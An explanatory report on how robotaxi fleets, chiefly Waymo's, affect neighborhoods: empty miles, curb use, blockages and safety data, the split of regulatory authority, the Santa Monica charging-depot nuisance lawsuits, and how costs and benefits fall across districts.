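# Robotaxis, Delivery Robots and Drones in Neighborhoods: Who Bears the Costs and Who Gets a Say

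## How driverless fleets use a city, and who authorizes them

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver inside. A rider summons it by phone, and software steers it using cameras and, in most fleets, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American fleet. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox run smaller ones. Wheeled robots deliver meals along the sidewalk, and drones deliver parcels by air.

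These fleets operate in places that other people already use. Someone crossing the street, or sleeping next to the lot where the cars charge, lives with some of the effects of Waymo's service without buying anything from the company. Economists call such an effect an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction. Disputes over driverless fleets are mostly about how these harms and benefits are distributed across places and groups, and who had the power to change or refuse them.

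### One day of a robotaxi fleet

A robotaxi starts its day at a depot, a lot where the company charges, cleans and parks its cars between trips. It leaves with a full battery and heads for a part of the city where the company expects riders. It stays inside its operating area, the mapped zone where the fleet is permitted and programmed to run. It waits, parked or circling, until a request arrives through the company's app or, in some cities, through Uber. It drives empty to the rider, stops at the curb, and unlocks when the rider presses a button on the phone. After the trip it stops at another curb, lets the rider out and drives off empty again. When the battery runs low, it returns to the depot and another car takes its place. Waymo offers rides around the clock.

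Waymo's vehicles had no passenger aboard for about 44 percent of the miles they drove in September 2025, according to state data cited in Planning Magazine's *As Robotaxis Arrive, Cities Face a New Transportation Challenge*. They drove most of these empty miles on the way to a pickup or while waiting for a request. Not all of this is extra traffic, because human taxi and ride-hail drivers also cruise between fares.

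The fleet also uses the curb heavily. Figures compiled in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) show that Waymo provides 1.4 million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area with a little over 1,200 cars. That is close to 40 rides per car per day, or nearly 80 stops to pick up or drop off passengers. Each stop takes space that a bus, a cyclist or a delivery van may also want.

### What reaches people who never ride

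The main effects around a depot are noise and light when neighbors are trying to sleep. Residents of Santa Monica, California, have fought over this, as the next section describes. Elsewhere in the city the effects are more mixed, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

The effect of robotaxis on traffic is among the least settled questions. Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning professor at UCLA, told Planning Magazine that it is easy to imagine cities "completely choked" by driverless cars, because the cars can stay on the road far longer than human drivers and have less need to park. Eric Iwersen, who directs transportation in Tempe, Arizona, said that robotaxis have neither raised nor lowered congestion there. Both could be right, because the Phoenix area had about 700 of the cars among 4.5 million residents, too few to test a forecast about much larger fleets. The hopeful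 forecast that shared fleets could lead people to give up their own cars, allowing cities to turn parking into housing or green space, is just as untested.

Blockages are better documented. During a large power outage in San Francisco in 2025, Waymo cars froze at intersections because they could not handle blinking red signals. Viktoriya Wise, the city's director of streets, has also seen robotaxis drive around police who were closing a lane and fail to recognize the hand signals of officers directing traffic. Officers now hold a car in place by putting a motorcycle in front of it, which she calls unsafe and costly. Waymo says its software has made great progress in reading hand signals. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* reported that the federal vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is trying to rein in robotaxis that keep getting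 in the way of emergency crews.

A robotaxi also has to monitor the street to drive on it. Its cameras capture pedestrians, front doors and parked cars, and nobody on the sidewalk can opt out. One passing car with a camera matters little, but a fleet that passes the same doors many times a day could gather a fairly full record of a neighborhood if the company kept the footage.

Lost driving work is a different kind of externality because it affects people by occupation rather than by where they live. Axios found that union leaders, citing lost jobs, have helped defeat robotaxi bills in many states. A driver who loses fares in central Washington may live well outside the city, in a place where no robotaxis run and local officials have no say in the matter.

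The strongest argument for the fleets is that they crash less than human drivers. Waymo compared its 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, up to June 2026, with what human drivers would have done over the same distance. Its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that caused an injury, a difference of 841, which implies roughly 185 such crashes instead of about 1,025. They had 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86 percent fewer with cyclists.

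The figures are the company's own, but differences this large would remain even if the benchmark were considerably off. Two other limits matter more to neighbors. First, the comparison is per mile, so a robotaxi trip makes people on the sidewalk safer only when it replaces a human-driven car trip, not a bus ride or a walk. Second, injury rates do not measure blocked fire engines or disrupted sleep.

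Riders gain as well, some of them a great deal. Claire Stanley of the American Council of the Blind, who uses a guide dog, told Planning Magazine that ride-hail drivers turn her away "left and right". She was almost 37 when she took her first trip in a driverless car, and it was the first time she had been in a vehicle by herself. This benefit goes to a customer, so it is not an externality, but it still belongs in any judgment about fairness because a rule that keeps robotaxis out of a district also keeps them from people like Stanley.

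### Where robotaxis ran in late 2026

Waymo carried public riders in 15 American metropolitan areas by November 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) gave the total as 14 cities on September 1, and Las Vegas followed on September 14.

Other published totals differ because they count different things. *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026) counts 16, apparently by treating San José as separate from San Francisco. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), a CNN report of November 17, uses a company figure of 13 "operating areas", a unit that evidently merges or omits some places on the longer lists. Rival companies run in some of the same places. Tesla's two-door Cybercab was running only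 in Austin and Dallas in early December, with Miami due on December 10 (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Zoox was carrying paying passengers in Las Vegas before Waymo arrived.

CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) pointed out that a fleet seldom covers a whole city, let alone its suburbs. The number of cities served is therefore a poor guide to who lives with the cars. In Las Vegas, the operating area in October was 24 square miles. The density of cars also varies widely. According to Herger's September figures, Los Angeles had more than 900 Waymo cars in just over 120 square miles, or around seven per square mile, while Phoenix had more than 500 in 350 square miles, or fewer than two per square mile. A resident of one zone can therefore meet several times as many robotaxis as a resident of another, though the gap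 between these two cities may have narrowed because Waymo has since enlarged its Los Angeles area.

Waymo's fleet has grown quickly, from about 3,000 cars in 11 cities in spring 2026 (Vital City, *Where's Waymo?*) to about 4,000 in 14 by September (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). The Boston Consulting Group expects about 350,000 American robotaxis, from all companies, by 2035. If that forecast is roughly right, the disputes so far concern a fleet about one percent that size.

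### Three levels of authority

In the United States, according to Axios, the federal government has traditionally set safety standards for vehicles, states have licensed drivers, and local governments have regulated the use of roads. Cities also control land through zoning, which affects where depots can go.

The division made sense when the car and the driver were separate. In a robotaxi, the software that drives is part of the car, so federal vehicle standards and state licenses now both apply to it. Congress has passed no law to resolve this overlap. The federal government can press a company to recall defective cars, and Waymo filed a recall report in June 2026 after its vehicles had entered closed freeway work zones on more than a dozen trips. The Trump administration is rewriting the old federal standards to accommodate cars that have no steering wheel or pedals.

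States make most decisions about whether and where a fleet may run. In California, two state agencies share this authority. The Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's larger service areas in August 2026, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo announces big CA service expansion across Bay Area, Los Angeles* (2026) reported. The Department of Motor Vehicles controls a separate permit. On November 5, three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into a closed stretch of Route 101, and on November 11 the department barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling the freeway operation "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, Potter reported, so California's decision also changed how its cars traveled in Phoenix and Miami.

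Nevada's transport regulator has approved up to 8,000 robotaxis over twelve months for Clark County, which contains Las Vegas, with ceilings of 1,000 for Waymo and 5,000 for Tesla, according to a Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *Waymo自駕計程車駛入拉斯維加斯 成美國第15座營運城市* (2026). The county total is twice the number Waymo operates in the whole country. By contrast, New York, Massachusetts and New Jersey require a trained human safety operator in the car who can intervene, which effectively rules out a commercial driverless service, according to Vital City.

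How much authority cities have over robotaxis depends on the state. *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here*, a guide from the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO), sorts cities into three situations. Legislatures in some states, including Florida and Texas, have barred cities from regulating any part of robotaxi testing or service, which is known as preemption. California uses a state permit system in place of local permits. States such as Washington and Illinois are still developing their rules and may leave cities some authority, although Axios lists both among the states where bills on driverless cars have failed.

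Even a preempted city keeps some general powers, and it tends to use them at the curb. Tempe decides where robotaxis may stop along more than five and a half miles of downtown curb, as part of managing the street for buses, streetcars and bicycles as well.

### Fair shares, fair decisions and degrees of local say

Philosophers distinguish distributive justice, the fairness of how benefits and burdens are shared, from procedural justice, the fairness of how the decision is made. Suppose a city needs one robotaxi depot. The council tells every household, holds hearings, takes a vote and picks a lot beside a block of apartments. The procedure was open, but one block gets all the noise while the whole city gets the rides. If the company instead leases ten small lots, one in each district, without telling anyone, the noise is spread evenly but residents have no say. A complaint about one kind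 of fairness is therefore not evidence about the other, and fixing one may not fix the other.

Procedural justice comes in degrees, and four rungs of a ladder are enough to compare most cases: notice, consultation, conditions and veto.

Notice means telling officials or residents what is going to happen. Waymo, for example, writes that it stays in regular contact with local officials "to keep them updated on our progress". Tampa's mayor, Jane Castor, publicly welcomed the September launch there, but under Florida's preemption law she could not have regulated it if she had objected.

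Consultation is a duty to hear local views but not to follow them. Austin has an informal version. City staff, who have logged 296 incidents with driverless cars since 2023, send the company the time and place of each problem and keep asking until a fix works. Lewis Leff, who runs this work for the city, told Planning Magazine that "we do expect the software to be changed", but under Texas law he cannot order the change. The arrangement can work well while the company wants the city's goodwill, but it does little for the city when the two disagree.

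Conditions allow a fleet to operate, but only on set terms. A bill before the council in Washington, D.C., would cap the number of robotaxis and tax them 15 cents a mile. The tax is meant to discourage empty cars from circling, since it would apply to every mile but only miles with a passenger earn a fare to cover it. Tempe's curb rules are a milder example.

A veto is the power to refuse permission or to withdraw it later. Under a rule of local consent, a local body or the residents hold that power, and the activity may not start or continue unless they agree. California's freeway order shows how powerful a veto is, but a state agency issued it, and San Francisco could not have. Josh Naramore of NACTO says city officials have "few — if any — tools" to align the companies' operations with city goals.

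It also matters who holds the power. A city council with a veto may act for the city as a whole and still accept a depot that the people next door would have refused. Giving those neighbors the veto would protect them, but it would let a single block decide for every rider in the city.

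## Santa Monica: living beside a robotaxi depot

Waymo charges its robotaxis at two parking lots in Santa Monica, a beach city bordering Los Angeles. In *Lawsuits fly in dispute over Waymo's Santa Monica charging station*, Ferris (2026) called the conflict over the lots the first serious dispute over robotaxi charging. The lots, at 1222 and 1310 Broadway, are beside several apartment buildings, and one is close to an elementary school. SMF Property Holdings owns the land, Voltera Power runs the chargers, and Waymo's cars come and go at all hours.

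### Permits for a 24-hour depot

Santa Monica approved the lots. According to Waymo's account, summarized in the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Waymo beats Santa Monica to the courthouse with surprise lawsuit*, the city issued permits to Voltera in October 2023 for an automated charging site that would serve a ride-hailing company's driverless fleet. Under the permits, the site would run 24 hours a day, with light cleaning and maintenance. Waymo started using it in November 2024.

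One part of the city government had approved the round-the-clock driverless depot without the transit director's knowledge. Anuj Gupta, the director of transit services, learned of it only after residents began complaining in February 2025, according to Palisades News' *Waymo Faces Escalating Tensions in Santa Monica Over Noise Complaints*, and he wrote to Waymo about the lack of notice.

State law helps to explain this. California requires cities to approve electric vehicle chargers through an administrative permit, without a public hearing, so that local objections don't slow the switch to electric cars. A city can require a fuller use permit only if it finds substantial evidence that the chargers could harm public health or safety. Any conditions it then sets must prevent that harm at the lowest possible cost, according to Los Angeles City Planning (2026). People living next to the lots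 therefore had no formal chance to object before the cars arrived.

Residents counted as many as 58 cars at a time on each lot. Estimates of the traffic vary widely. The Samohi, the student newspaper of Santa Monica High School, reported upwards of 300 vehicles a day passing through the neighborhood, while Santa Monica Daily Press' *Santa Monica Orders Waymo to Halt Overnight Operations at Charging Facilities* cited estimates of 200 an hour. At that hourly rate, 4,800 vehicles would pass through in a day, sixteen times The Samohi's figure, but the estimate may describe a busy hour. Even 300 a day averages about one car every five minutes, day and night.

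### Noise, lights and blocked cars

The beeping of reversing cars angered neighbors most. They told the city that they woke to 12, 24, 40 or 85 beeps in a row. They also described humming chargers, workers talking loudly, cars clunking over manhole covers, and headlights and taillights flashing into their homes. Late at night on November 2, 2025, dozens of Waymo cars filled the alley behind the lots, and attendants took about 20 minutes to clear them. The city worried that such a queue could block an ambulance or fire engine.

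Twelve residents gave sworn statements. One mother said the noise woke her autistic five-year-old son two to four nights a week, and that he had slept better before the lot opened. Paula Achter, who is 69 and works from home, said she had changed her sleeping habits and moved her work to another part of her apartment. She also believed the cars had driven away the birds she used to hear, but this is a guess about the cause and much weaker evidence than her account of her own sleep.

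City staff measured the sound and found that it broke no local noise limit. They also believed that federal rules required the beeping, so there seemed to be little they could do. But Waymo later consulted federal regulators and, by its own account, used software to cut the noise of reversing by more than 90 percent.

By then, some neighbors had started blocking the cars themselves. They put orange cones in the alley or stood in front of the cars, which stopped and held up those behind them, a tactic the neighbors called "stacking the Waymos". One man, known as Stacker One, told The Samohi that he began in late January 2025 because the city had done nothing, and that he wanted to do anything that could make Waymo stop. Waymo took one resident to court for blocking its cars but failed to get a temporary restraining order.

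Waymo used the blockades in its defense, arguing that neighbors had created part of the nuisance they were complaining about and that some of the city's witnesses belonged to a group chat called the "stacking committee". MyNewsLA's *Judge* (2026) reports that Waymo's lawyers said Achter had called herself "stacker P" and volunteered for overnight missions. The city's lawyer, Romy Ganschow, replied that Waymo was quoting residents' messages out of context and blaming victims.

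This defense covers only part of the disturbance. In its complaint, Waymo attributed about 15 percent of congestion incidents to deliberate blocking by one resident, so most incidents had some other cause. Blocking also cannot explain the lights or reversing noise on nights when no one blocks the cars. But the blocking does make the residents' worst nights harder to use as evidence, since a judge has to ask who caused them.

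### The council's order and two lawsuits

In October 2025, city officials met with the companies and asked them what they could do about overnight work. Ganschow says the city then heard little for about a month. On November 18, the council voted 6-0 to demand that Waymo, Voltera and the landowner stop all operations at the lots from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m., and to sue if they refused.

They did not stop, and talks continued into December. On December 10, the city offered an alternative, a list of ten demands. Among other things, Waymo would have to keep cars from lining up in nearby alleys, let them into the lots one at a time, turn off exterior lights during charging and restrict overnight driving within half a mile. Ganschow says Waymo found it too burdensome to send the cars on wider routes. Waymo says the city insisted that the company satisfy every neighbor who complained.

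Waymo sued on December 17, asking the court to declare its overnight work lawful. The city sued a week later to have the lots declared a public nuisance.

Waymo had a serious case, since a company that invests on the strength of a permit can reasonably expect to rely on it. The permits Voltera obtained stated what the lots were for, and the city approved 24-hour use by granting them. As late as September 2025, city staff confirmed that overnight charging could continue and said that noise complaints had subsided. Waymo had banned vacuuming at night, put up barriers, planted bamboo and cypress as screens, and slowed its cars to under 10 mph in the alleys. It says it used one of those alleys because city transportation staff asked it to. Two days before suing, it released software meant to switch off the lights of charging cars and cut long waits by more than half. The city had never formally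 cited Waymo for a violation.

### How a judge decides whether a depot is a public nuisance

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance broadly, to include anything that offends the senses or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public when it affects a whole neighborhood or a considerable number of people at the same time, even if some suffer more than others. The interference must also be substantial and unreasonable by the standards of an ordinary person. A complaint from one unusually light sleeper would not be enough, so the number of residents with similar accounts mattered.

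A nuisance case can take years to reach trial, so the city asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the trial is over. The judge weighs how likely the city is to win at trial together with which side a wrong ruling on the injunction would hurt more in the meantime.

On July 27, 2026, Judge Bradley Phillips granted the injunction and barred Waymo from operating the lots between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. According to the City of Santa Monica's *Court grants City's request for preliminary injunction pausing overnight operations* (2026), he found a reasonable probability that the city would prove that the noise, lights and traffic were a nuisance. He also found that residents were being harmed more than the injunction would harm Waymo, because the company could still offer rides at night with cars charged during the day. He accepted that Waymo had tried to fix the problems, but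 wrote that its efforts had not been "sufficiently successful to eliminate the public nuisance that is created", as quoted in Fox LA's *Waymo Santa Monica charging lots banned from overnight operations* (2026).

The noise readings did not decide the case because noise can stay within a decibel limit and still be a nuisance. Even if each beep from a car is under the limit, repeated beeping can wake someone. A judge can also consider the lights and traffic under nuisance law.

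The permits also did not settle whether the depot was a nuisance. California exempts an activity from nuisance law only when a statute expressly authorizes it, and its courts read that exemption narrowly. In a 1979 case about Los Angeles International Airport, the state supreme court held that laws authorizing airports did not protect the city from nuisance claims over jet noise. A city permit to charge cars around the clock offers even weaker protection, because it was not issued by a legislature and it allows a use of land without approving every effect of that use.

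Waymo's better argument may be based on the state charging law. If cities may restrict chargers only on specific health or safety grounds, ordering them closed overnight for the neighbors' comfort could conflict with that law. The city can answer that lost sleep is a health harm, or that it is objecting to the servicing and movement of a fleet rather than the chargers. Judge Phillips's order rests on a prediction of who will win, so the question remains open for trial.

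### What the appeal court did

Waymo appealed within days and asked Phillips to suspend the injunction during the appeal. He refused on August 7. Waymo's lawyers had described "sweeping, irrevocable harm" to thousands of riders. MyNewsLA's *Waymo Denied Stay of Injunction for Overnight Charging* (2026) reported that the judge found the request relied mainly on a marketing employee's statement that appeared to be hearsay.

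Waymo then asked the state Court of Appeal for a writ of supersedeas, an order that pauses enforcement of a lower court's decision during an appeal. The court granted a temporary pause on August 14, before receiving the city's written opposition. Waymo told the city that it would resume overnight work that evening. The injunction had been in force for 18 days.

The court later extended the pause on the injunction until Waymo's appeal is decided. *Waymo Wins Appeal in Santa Monica Charging Facility Case* (Hall, 2026) reported on September 15 that the court had "overturned" the injunction, but the order it quotes grants the petition for supersedeas and leaves the injunction "stayed during the pendency of the appeal". The court did not decide the appeal or find that the lots are not a nuisance. If Waymo loses the appeal, the overnight ban can take effect again.

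The quoted order gives no reasons, but it may rest on a California rule. Under that rule, as the law firm Meyers Nave explains it, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that changes the existing state of affairs, but not one that preserves it. Waymo had been running the lots at night for about 20 months, so it could argue that the ban changed the existing state of affairs. The city could reply that a court order to stop a nuisance is an ordinary prohibition, which an appeal doesn't automatically suspend.

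Phillips had also scheduled a status conference for October 23 to review possible fixes at the lots. Neither the city nor the local press appears to have published the conference's outcome or any decision on the appeal. The September stay is the last known ruling. If it still holds, Waymo can work at the lots at night in early December. The stay also leaves Waymo under less pressure to offer fixes than when Phillips set the conference.

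### Zoning for the next depot

Santa Monica cannot decide whether robotaxis may drive on its streets, because state agencies issue those permits. San Francisco had already lost a lawsuit over the state's decision to let Waymo expand there. But cities can regulate the land that depots occupy. Santa Monica could use nuisance law to act against lots it had already approved, and it can use zoning to set terms for new ones.

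In July 2026 the council voted 7-0 for emergency zoning rules, after the planning director warned that the city had no standards for a pending application and several inquiries. Santa Monica Next's *Council Briefs* (2026), a meeting summary prepared with help from AI, gives the main terms. The rules create a land use called "light fleet-based service for autonomous vehicles" and confine it to certain commercial areas, including Auto Row and parts of Lincoln and Olympic boulevards. Operators may not clean, maintain or service cars within 100 feet of residential zoning from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m.

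New depots can still charge cars all night, and cars can enter and leave to do so. The city changed an earlier draft of the rules that would have effectively banned overnight charging. It therefore allows at new depots some of the activity it asked a judge to stop on Broadway. That may be defensible if new sites have better entrances and fewer homes nearby, but a rule against overnight cleaning would not have stopped the reversing cars or the queues in the alley.

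San Francisco made fleet charging a separate land use earlier, in 2022. San Francisco Planning's *EV Charging Locations and Fleet Charging* (2022) proposed barring it in most residential districts, allowing it outright in most industrial districts and requiring special approval in many other districts. Such approval normally involves a public hearing, where neighbors can ask for conditions before a company builds anything.

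Culver City, a few miles from Santa Monica, had the same chance in August 2026. Its zoning code had no rules for driverless fleets, and operators were asking about sites. According to the City of Culver City's *City Council Meeting Summary, August 10, 2026* (2026), the council considered a 45-day freeze on permits while staff wrote rules with Santa Monica's light and noise problems in mind. The freeze did not pass, so companies could apply under the existing code while staff wrote the rules.

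### Who lives there and who rides

Waymo says the depot supports its whole Los Angeles service area. The company recorded more than 50,000 rides that started or ended in Santa Monica in November 2025, or about 1,700 a day. It also says some women feel safer riding at night without an unfamiliar driver.

The neighbors are a much smaller group. The Samohi put the number directly affected at more than 25. Many live in apartments, and Santa Monica for Renters Rights, a tenants' group, backed the city in court. Tenants could move to escape the noise, but Santa Monica has rent control, so a long-standing tenant who leaves may give up a low rent. The Broadway lots had belonged to car dealerships, which made them an obvious place to park and charge cars. Nothing here shows that the companies chose them because of who lived nearby. Later sections cover research on why unwanted facilities end up where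 they do.

Either side can cite the small number of neighbors. If 25 people lose sleep so that thousands can ride, the total benefit may well exceed the total harm. Yet each rider could probably bear a slightly longer wait or a slightly higher fare more easily than a neighbor could another year of broken nights. The judge's reasoning about daytime charging suggests that riders could keep most of the service while the neighbors slept. Waymo disputes this. Whether it is right depends on how many cars it can charge by day, which Waymo is best placed to prove.

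### What a lawsuit cannot repair

The city won an injunction about 20 months after the lots opened, and it lasted 18 days. No later ruling can restore residents' lost sleep, though a court could in principle award money for it. The city asked for the overnight work to stop.

The lawsuit also put burdens on the people it was meant to help that they would not have faced at a planning hearing. Because the public nuisance case was the city's, the neighbors took part as witnesses, and most had no lawyer. Waymo demanded their messages, photographs and records of contacts with unions and advocacy groups. Nancy Taylor, who lives beside the lots, told The Samohi that she spent about 16 hours answering and felt she was "being treated like a criminal". Waymo's lawyers accuse Achter of helping to block the cars, and the judge ordered her to hand over documents and testify after finding the material potentially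 relevant to the case.

By the time the case reached a judge, both sides also had more to lose. Waymo had built its Los Angeles network around the lots, and the city was challenging a use it had permitted. In 2023, while the lots were still being planned, the two could have discussed quieter reversing, screens, routes and servicing hours. Waymo later adopted several of these measures, so they were evidently feasible.

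A hearing might not have prevented the dispute. Few people in 2023 had lived next to a robotaxi depot, and the neighbors and planners could not easily have predicted 85 beeps in a row. State law would also have limited any conditions the city set. A permit requiring a review after six months of operation could have dealt with problems nobody foresaw, and Waymo would have known from the start that its hours might change.

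## Counting a robotaxi fleet's costs and benefits street by street

The Santa Monica depot supports rides across Los Angeles, but its noise stays on one block. Judging whether a whole city shares such costs and benefits fairly requires knowing how many rides each neighborhood takes, how many robotaxis pass through it, and how many injuries the fleet prevents or causes there. California makes robotaxi companies report much of this, but the public data is much better for statewide totals than for neighborhoods.

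### Miles with nobody aboard

Waymo's quarterly reports to the California Public Utilities Commission split its driving into miles spent waiting for a request, miles to a pickup and miles with a passenger. Abdelhalim added up the figures from August 2023 to December 2025 in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (May 2026). Across 86 million miles and nearly 14 million trips, the cars had a passenger aboard for 53.6 percent of the distance. The share was 36 percent in the first month and leveled off at 55 to 57 percent from mid-2025.

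The share of miles driven with a passenger has since risen a little. The monthly figures on Platform Aeronaut, a site that compiles the state filings, work out to 59 percent with a passenger and 41 percent empty for April to June 2026. The cars drove about 26 percent of all miles while waiting and 15 percent on the way to pickups. Zoox, which gave only about 13,000 rides in California that June, drove 57 percent of its miles empty, according to the same site.

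People who live along the route will notice the number of empty miles more than the percentage of miles driven empty. In May 2025, Waymo's cars drove about 2.4 million empty miles in California, 44 percent of their total. A year later the share had fallen to 41 percent, but the empty miles had risen to almost 4 million because the service had grown.

How much of this is extra traffic depends on what each ride replaces. In spring 2026, an average Waymo trip covered 3.9 miles with a passenger and 2.7 without. Human ride-hail drivers cover more than 40 percent of their miles without a passenger, according to an estimate Abdelhalim cites, so a robotaxi that replaces an Uber adds little traffic. One that replaces a trip in the rider's own car adds most of the 2.7 empty miles, and one that replaces a walk or a bus ride adds all 6.6 miles. The filings don't record what riders would have done otherwise.

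They also don't show publicly where the empty miles are driven. The company decides where a car waits between trips, and by the end of 2025 that wait averaged about 18 minutes. Streetsblog California's *Driverless taxis spend as much time without passengers as normal taxis* (2026) quotes the transportation writer David Zipper as saying that "the presence of empty robotaxis does thicken traffic". That is surely true of streets where they circle, but the published totals don't show which streets those are.

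### Which neighborhoods get the rides

The state has much of the missing detail. According to the CPUC, companies with full commercial permits must report trips by zip code and census tract, a small area that usually holds a few thousand people. But Waymo has claimed confidentiality for parts of its reports, and the public versions omit those parts while the agency reviews the claims, according to the CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* page.

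Older data releases show roughly where people use robotaxis in San Francisco. In 2024, Teslarati described data showing that more than 12,000 rides ended in one tract in Mission Bay, a redeveloped district of offices, apartments and a hospital. Every tract in the city had some rides, but Bayview, Excelsior, Ingleside and the area around the Outer Sunset had fewer. KTVU's *Waymo ridership skyrocketed in SF this year* found the heaviest use in the Tenderloin, Union Square, Nob Hill and Chinatown.

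The busy areas are dense and central, while the quiet ones are toward the edges. This doesn't look like a simple split between rich and poor. The Tenderloin and Chinatown are among the city's poorest neighborhoods and had many rides, but Bayview is also poor and had few, as did the better-off Outer Sunset. Many rides in the Tenderloin may have carried hotel guests and theatergoers, so the high count there doesn't prove that residents took those rides.

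The map is also out of date. By the last quarter of 2025, Waymo's California service had reached 1,796 census tracts, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, but that summary doesn't give trip counts for each tract.

There seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that links actual robotaxi service to income or race. Such a study would not be hard to do with complete trip records, since the Census Bureau publishes income and race data for the same tracts that Waymo uses in its reports. The main obstacle is that outsiders can't see all of those records.

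Researchers have modeled services that don't exist yet. In *Equity Impacts of Public Transit Network Redesign with Shared Autonomous Mobility Services*, Ng, Raymer and colleagues (2025) simulated a public transit network for Greater Chicago in which shared driverless vehicles carry people to stations or directly between zones. For each zone, they calculated the share of the region's jobs that a resident could reach within 45 or 60 minutes and compared it with the share reachable by car. They ran the model once to minimize total costs and once to give priority to low-income areas.

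Adding the driverless vehicles generally narrowed the gap between transit and driving, especially in parts of the city and suburbs with poor transit. The paper concludes that such a service can make access fairer, particularly when planners explicitly aim for fairness.

The Chicago model assumes a planner who pools riders and connects the vehicles to trains and buses. Waymo sells separate rides at a price it sets, and its California trips carried about 1.4 passengers on average. The Chicago result is therefore better evidence of what a transit agency could do with driverless vehicles than of what a private fleet will do. UC ITS, a University of California transportation institute, counts a new service as improving access to jobs when it can compete with existing ones on both time and cost. Frequent robotaxi service near a low-wage worker's home doesn't help with the commute if the fare is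 too high.

Some members of the public already expect this. *Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicles on Transport Injustices* (Martínez-Buelvas, Rakotonirainy and colleagues, 2024) drew on 30 interviews in Brisbane, Australia. One pedestrian hoped the cars would go to people with disabilities but expected them to go to people who could afford a Tesla. Interviews like these record fears, and the trip data that could test them are mostly not public.

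### Who shares in the safety gain

The newest comparison of robotaxi and human injury rates is Waymo's own, over 270 million miles. Besides the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes described earlier, Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries. The 95 percent figure is less certain because serious crashes are rarer.

Waymo's *From the road* (2026) explains that the company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas over the same period, counting every crash regardless of fault. The company also adjusts the human benchmark for where its fleet drives, as Waymo (2025) describes in its release notes. A mile downtown involves more chances to hit someone than a mile in a quiet suburb, so without the adjustment, a fleet that drives mostly downtown would look worse than it is. The benchmark covers surface streets, so the comparison is weak evidence about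 freeways.

Empty miles reduce the safety benefit of robotaxis, but by less than Zipper suggested when he told Streetsblog California that they seem to counteract the companies' safety claims. A Waymo car has a passenger aboard for 59 percent of the distance it drives, so it drives about 1.7 miles for every passenger mile. If each mile driven has 18 percent of the human rate of injury crashes, each passenger mile has about 31 percent of the rate of a private car driven the same distance, so a ride that replaces a car trip keeps most of the safety benefit.

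Another objection is that if robotaxis are so safe, one might expect citywide traffic injuries and deaths to fall. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) pointed out that San Francisco had 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025. (The article calls this a 2.6 percent rise, but it is 0.4 percent.) Deaths rose from 26 to 27.

But the fleet was too small for a drop in injuries to show up clearly in the city's totals. Waymo's figures imply about three fewer injury crashes per million miles, and its cars drove about 67 million miles in all of California in 2025, which works out to roughly 200 fewer crashes statewide. Even if half of those were in San Francisco, the effect would be a few percent of the city's yearly injuries, and ordinary variation could hide it. The city totals are a good reason not to expect robotaxis to fix street safety soon, but they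 can't show whether Waymo's estimate is wrong.

Poorer neighborhoods in the United States tend to have more road deaths, so they could gain the most from safer cars. If the 82 percent reduction held everywhere, replacing a human-driven mile would prevent more injuries on a dangerous street than on a safe one. The benefit to poorer areas depends on how many human-driven miles the fleet replaces there, and on whether its cars do as well on wide, fast roads with few crosswalks as they do elsewhere.

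How much Waymo's fleet drives in poorer districts and its injury rate there are both unknown. Waymo's headline results pool whole metropolitan areas. Its release notes describe a data file on spatial distribution, which could help a researcher estimate the amount of driving in poorer districts. Estimating injury rates there would be much harder because Waymo's comparison rests on only about 185 injury crashes across five metropolitan areas. Counts of all collisions are also small at the local level. Robotaxi Tracker lists 266 in California in the last quarter of 2025, spread over 191 tracts.

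Dangerous streets may also get more of the blockages. In a January 2023 letter, San Francisco's transportation authority wrote that reported robotaxi failures clustered downtown, on transit and bicycle routes, and on the 12 percent of streets where more than 68 percent of severe and fatal crashes occur. That evidence, quoted in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), is nearly four years old and came largely from 911 calls and public reports, which miss many failures late at night. Still, the same fleet could plausibly bring a neighborhood both fewer injuries and more stalled cars.

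### Two invented districts

A district's rides, passing traffic and safety don't always rise and fall together. Suppose, hypothetically, that a depot in district A serves 200 cars, and each returns twice a day. Each return adds two passes on A's streets, one on the way in and one on the way out, so the depot creates 800 passes a day. A's residents take 60 rides a day. District B has no depot, but its residents take 900 rides a day, and robotaxis make 1,800 passes on its streets.

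Suppose also that a robotaxi pass carries one fifth of the injury risk of a human-driven pass, which is close to Waymo's own figure. A's 800 passes then carry as much risk as 160 human-driven ones. The district becomes safer only if human-driven passes fall by more than 160 a day.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi passes a day | 800 | 1,800 |
| Residents' rides a day | 60 | 900 |
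| Passes per ride | about 13 | 2 |
| Human-driven passes that must disappear to break even | 160 | 360 |
| Most that residents' own rides could remove, at two passes each | 120 | 1,800 |

The last row matters most. Suppose every ride in A replaces a trip in a human-driven car that would have made two passes on A's streets. That removes 120 passes, which is too few to make the district safer unless people from elsewhere also stop driving through. In B, it is enough if one ride in five replaces a car trip.

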